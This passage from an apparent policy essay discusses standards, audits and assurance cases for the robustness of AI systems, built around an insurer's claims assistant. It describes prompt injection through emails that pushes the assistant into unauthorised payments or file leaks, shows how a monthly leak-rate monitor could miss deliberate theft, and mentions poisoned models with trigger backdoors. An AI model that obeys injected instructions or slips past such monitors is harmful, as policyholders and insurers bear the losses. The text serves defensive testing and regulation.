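Claims assistants need a gentler version of the test, because a successful injection on the live system could send a real policyholder's file to the testers. The insurer can run most attacks on a copy with fictitious customers and use the live system only to see whether staff react when something opens the decoy file. Three years is also too long to wait, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

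### The assurance case

An assurance case can combine all this evidence. It states a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "no email can make the assistant send one customer's file to another", then gives the supporting evidence and the assumptions on which the claim depends. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend that every case state the residual risk. They argue that for many AI systems nobody can offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the case has to rely on tests and statistics.

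The format lets a firm use the right kind of evidence for each claim. The insurer can use a proof to support a payment limit and attack tests to support resistance to injected instructions. The format also makes claims without evidence easy to spot.

A firm may write its safety case to persuade rather than to find dangers. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case, which should have revealed the danger, was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A deployer could easily assume the same of an assistant that has run for a year without a known attack.

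A standard can reduce this danger by requiring the firm to fix its acceptance criteria before testing, record the evidence against each claim as well as for it, and have someone outside the project try to refute the argument. The case should also include attack results with exact counts, a statement of the attacker's strength, and a list of the limits that software enforces. An assurance case is the best of the four options if it meets these requirements, but otherwise it is only a more readable form of process evidence.

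### Who should set the thresholds?

A general standard can define how to test, but it cannot sensibly set one threshold for every use. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the test methods and sector standards to set the thresholds.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, propose a similar structure. For any claim of robustness, they ask which aspect of performance has to stay stable and against what changes. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a Chinese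 hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured robustness, but against different changes, so neither result could replace the other.

Under the proposal, general standards would contain shared terms and principles. Each sector would add a list of the relevant changes and attacks, and a public repository would recommend tests, benchmarks and ways to set thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues worry that general standards alone leave so much open that firms will comply only superficially.

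Providers can also use sensitivity to context as an excuse for not testing attacks. The tuberculosis study included no attacks, but researchers have fooled X-ray classifiers before, so a provider should not be allowed to omit them just because its study concerned different hospitals. A sector standard should list the attacks that every provider must test and require a published reason for any omission.

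Standards committees can set pass/fail criteria. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* describes an October 2026 specification, TS 104 275, that includes them along with test scenarios. The specification covers people misusing image and video generators, a narrower problem than attacks on models in general.

When a firm's customers or strangers would bear the loss, a regulator should set the threshold or at least approve it. The insurer can set its own threshold for forged payments, because it pays for them, but it shouldn't do so for leaks of policyholders' files, because the policyholders would bear that loss.

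### What should an audit cover?

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them, on subjects including the people involved, the data, the model, monitoring and reporting. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were a 4 or a 5. Two practitioners pointed out in written comments that the list neglected models and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover them. This requirement matters a great deal to deployers such as the insurer, whose assistant depends on somebody else's model.

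Several of the requirements would strengthen any assurance case. An audit should state what it leaves out, who chose and paid the auditor, and how any restriction on access weakens its conclusion. If money or time ran short, the conclusion should cover only what the auditors assessed. The list also requires auditors to check whether a defence works, for example whether adversarial training made a model more resistant, and not simply record that the developer used it.

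The ratings are weaker evidence. Four in ten respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in such an audit or assessment. People also readily agree with sensible requirements when they don't have to choose between them and nobody mentions the cost. Auditors have not yet tried the full list in a real audit, so nobody knows how long the 44 requirements take to check or whether checking them would reveal more weaknesses than a shorter list would.

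Like most published standards, the list contains no thresholds. An auditor could meet all 44 requirements and still conclude that a model is easy to attack, which is a reasonable result for an audit but not for a certificate.

### Self-assessment or outside auditors?

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems under the AI Act. But Jacobs and colleagues explain that providers of biometric systems can do this only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

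Outside assessment has the advantage of continuing after approval. A notified body keeps checking the provider's quality management and can run further tests on the system. The self-assessment procedure requires only one assessment of quality management. Providers who use it must still monitor their own systems, but no assessor later checks whether they do. Jacobs and colleagues consider continuing surveillance essential for a conclusive result. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises private assessors and might gain work from wider outside assessment, but the text of the Act supports their description of the gap.

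Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too, since the firms they assess usually pay them. In Owotogbe and colleagues' study, 97 of 128 respondents agreed that audits should include independent review. The researchers labelled this "strongly supported", but would not have done so if two fewer respondents had agreed. A standard can require firms to disclose who chose and paid the assessor. A regulator can go further and assign assessors itself, at least for systems that can injure people.

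ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would help both kinds of assessor. A notice carried by Wired-Gov in January 2026 listed it as still in development, and there seems to have been no news since. Until it is published, two assessors can apply EN 304 223 to the same assistant and reach different results without either making a mistake.

Companies are already selling outside assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution launched three schemes in October 2026. One assesses finished language-model applications, including the firm's own data, instructions and filters, which is the right thing to test. The scheme measures qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, but the report doesn't mention resistance to attacks. A claims assistant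 could score well on these qualities and still approve a payment because of an instruction in an email.

Who tests a system should depend on who would suffer from an attack. Self-assessment is adequate when the firm would bear nearly all the possible loss. If an attack could injure a patient or expose many people's files, outsiders who had no part in building the system should run the attack tests. For a smaller system, the firm could use its own staff for routine checks and bring in outsiders only before launch and after major changes.

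### What should auditors and the public see?

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the firm's own test results.

The access auditors need depends on the attack they are checking for. To check whether outsiders can misuse the claims assistant, they need its logs, its permissions and the filter's design. The model's weights would add little, and the insurer doesn't have them. To check an image classifier against evasion, auditors need the weights, because some defences stop attack programs from finding a weakness without removing it. To check for poisoning, they need records of the training data, because a backdoor may respond only to a particular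 sticker, which they are unlikely to find by submitting test images.

A standard should list the access an auditor needs to verify each claim. If a developer refuses that access, the auditor should not be able to certify the claim. A developer with good reasons to protect its weights can let auditors run tests on its premises, or supply a sealed test environment where they can reproduce its results.

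People exposed to an attack currently stand to see very little of the evidence of defence. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out which documents each group should get. Assessors receive test protocols, results and logs. The firm that operates the system receives "monitoring dashboards and alerts". Users and other affected people receive public summaries about fairness, transparency and safety. An insurer that buys a system would therefore not automatically get the developer's attack results, although it needs them to set its limits.

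Developers have a fair reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of which attacks work would help attackers. But a buyer doesn't need the text of the attacks. A public summary can give the system's version, the claim, the attacker's strength, the number of attempts and successes, what the testers left out and the date the evidence expires. The insurer's outside testers and its regulator can see the rest. A journalist or a consumer group might read the summary on behalf of policyholders, who probably won't read it themselves.

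### When does evidence expire?

ETSI TS 104 008 addresses frequent model updates through continuous assessment. A firm turns each requirement into something software can measure, with a threshold and a schedule. The software collects the evidence, compares it with the threshold and updates the system's conformity status. It runs whenever the firm deploys a new model, at regular intervals, and after events such as a security alert.

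The firm can use the results for a self-assessment or give them to an outside body. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke as new measurements arrive. A supplier's results can feed automatically into its customer's assessment, so an insurer could learn at once that the latest version of its supplier's language model had failed a test.

The worked example in TS 104 008 shows what can go wrong. A firm's assistant summarises customers' requests and drafts replies. Software scans its outputs and logs for personal data every week and after each new deployment. The firm tolerates personal data in at most 0.5% of these outputs and logs, partly because detectors raise false alarms. In the example month, the rate is 0.3%, and the report lists the system as "conformant".

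Suppose the scan covers 10,000 outputs in a month and 40 of them are files an attacker has stolen. The rate is 0.4%, so the system still passes. A rate measured on ordinary traffic shows how often the system leaks by accident, but not whether an attacker can make it leak on demand, and a monthly average can hide a disastrous leak that happened in one afternoon. For theft, a standard should therefore fail a system after a single confirmed case.

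Continuous measurement detects change well, but it is a poor substitute for tests by skilled attackers, which no firm can run every night. Bisconti and Galisai accept that repeating a full evaluation after each update could be too expensive. They suggest that standards specify what firms should monitor continuously, what they should test periodically and which changes call for a formal reassessment, with the rule for deciding written down in advance.

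For the claims assistant, a new model version should trigger new attack tests, but the proof of the payment limits still holds. A new refund tool may give the assistant another route to the bank, so the engineers have to prove the limits again even though the model is the same. If the developer changes the model without notice, the insurer's test results should count as expired from the day of the change. This would give deployers a strong reason to insist on fixed versions in their contracts.

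### What can small firms afford?

If outside testers charge 1,000 euros a day and one campaign takes a day, 20 campaigns cost an insurer 20,000 euros. Two hundred insurers using the same model and agent software would together spend 4 million euros, mostly on repeating the same test.

They could share one test instead. Running 100 campaigns against the common system would cost 100,000 euros, or 500 per insurer. Each insurer would then spend perhaps two days and 2,000 euros checking its own permissions and connections. The total falls to 500,000 euros, and the larger sample gives better evidence. If 15 of the 100 campaigns succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 22%, compared with 34% after three successes in 20. These prices are invented, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets financial firms pool a threat-led test of a shared technology supplier in some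 circumstances.

A test shared by several insurers covers only what their deployments have in common. An insurer whose assistant can open every policyholder's file can't rely on a test in which the assistant could open only one. The developer is well placed to organise the shared test because it knows which insurers use its model, but the insurers should choose the testers.

Standards can also require less evidence for systems that can do little harm. One practitioner warned Owotogbe and colleagues against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed different requirements for different levels of risk. A shop's AI assistant that only answers questions about opening hours may need no more than a page of documentation and a free scanner. The requirements should depend on what the system can do rather than the size of the firm, since a policyholder loses just as much when a small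 insurer leaks her file. If a firm cannot afford the evidence required for a payment function, its staff can handle the payments instead.

### Three common objections

Critics of testing requirements argue that firms will train to the test, and firms will do so if the test is a fixed list. The remedy is to keep part of the test secret, replace it regularly and include testers who adapt to the defence. Training to beat skilled testers who keep changing their approach is much closer to improving the system. Developers can still learn a particular team's habits, so firms should change testers from time to time.

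Certificates can also create false confidence. The British Standards Institution cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Few of those leaders will ask what the organisation tested. A certificate should state which kind of attacker and which system version the tests covered, and it should expire. An insurer that reads "tested against members of the public with one day each" knows not to rely on the certificate for protection against organised criminals. Some buyers will ignore this, but the wording would make it harder for them or the seller to claim later that they had been misled.

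The hardest objection to answer is that standards become outdated faster than committees can revise them. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks may become obsolete within months. They suggest a repository, managed by the European standards bodies, where providers could propose new tests between official revisions. But its contents would be informative only, so a provider could ignore a new attack until the next revision. Providers may also favour tests that their own products pass.

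The duty to state a threat model, test the worst kind of attack and report exact counts should last for many years. The list of attacks will change, so a standard could put it in a dated annex that the standards body updates every few months. Both independent researchers and providers could propose entries. Firms would have, say, six months to test against a new entry, or a few weeks if criminals are already using the attack. For standards that support EU law, the Commission would probably have to find a way to give these updates legal effect, because the presumption of conformity applies to the version it has cited.

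### An evidence file for the claims assistant

The table is an example of the one-page record a standard could require the insurer to keep. All its figures are invented, and it is not a template from any existing standard. In an earlier test, three of 20 campaigns sent money to an account that was not on a policy. The insurer has since added software that blocks such payments, whatever the model requests, and has run new tests.

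The file uses different evidence for the two main dangers. The claims about protecting policyholders rest on limits in ordinary software, and the attack tests only check that the engineers have missed nothing. The evidence for the claim about dishonest policyholders comes from tests of the model. The insurer accepts a high rate of successful attacks here because each loss is small and falls on the insurer, and it set the 50% threshold before testing began.

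| Part | What the file contains | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model version in use since 3 March, the email filter and the agent software. The assistant reads emails and bills, opens the file of the customer who wrote and pays up to 500 euros per claim. | Head of IT |
| Claims | (a) No email can make the assistant pay out more than 5,000 euros a day, pay an account that is not on the policy, or send a customer's file to an address that is not on that customer's policy. (b) A dishonest policyholder who sends 100 emails obtains an unjustified payment less than 50% of the time. | Head of claims |
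| Threat model | A policyholder who knows what a genuine claim looks like and sees the outcome; a stranger who can send thousands of emails. Both know the filter's design. Neither controls the insurer's servers or a customer's mailbox. | Head of security |
| Design limits | Software outside the model enforces every limit in claim (a). An engineer from outside the project has proved that it does, including when requests arrive at the same moment, and has confirmed that no other route to the bank exists. | The engineer |
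| Tests | Policyholder: 4 of 20 campaigns succeeded (20%, with a 95% upper bound of 40%). Stranger: 0 of 20 (upper bound 14%). Control: the policyholder attack succeeded in 9 of 10 campaigns against a copy without the filter. Honest claims wrongly held back: 6 of 300. | Outside testers |
| Supplier's evidence | The developer's own attack results for this model version, and its written promise of 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. | The developer |
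| Not tested | Instructions hidden in attached images or already present in customer files. | Outside testers |
| Residual risk | Up to 5,000 euros for each day that an attack goes unnoticed. False claims that look genuine. Summaries that mislead staff about larger payments. Anyone who takes over a customer's mailbox can read the replies to that customer. | A board member |
| Monitoring | 200 test emails every night, of which the assistant normally obeys two. At eight or more, payments stop; chance alone should cause this less than once in two years. Any attempt to open the decoy file suspends the assistant. | Head of security |
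| What triggers a new test | A new model version or filter: repeat the attack tests. A new tool, permission or payment route: prove the limits again, then repeat the attack tests. A newly published attack or a real incident: try that attack and variants of it. Otherwise, repeat everything after 12 months. | Head of IT |
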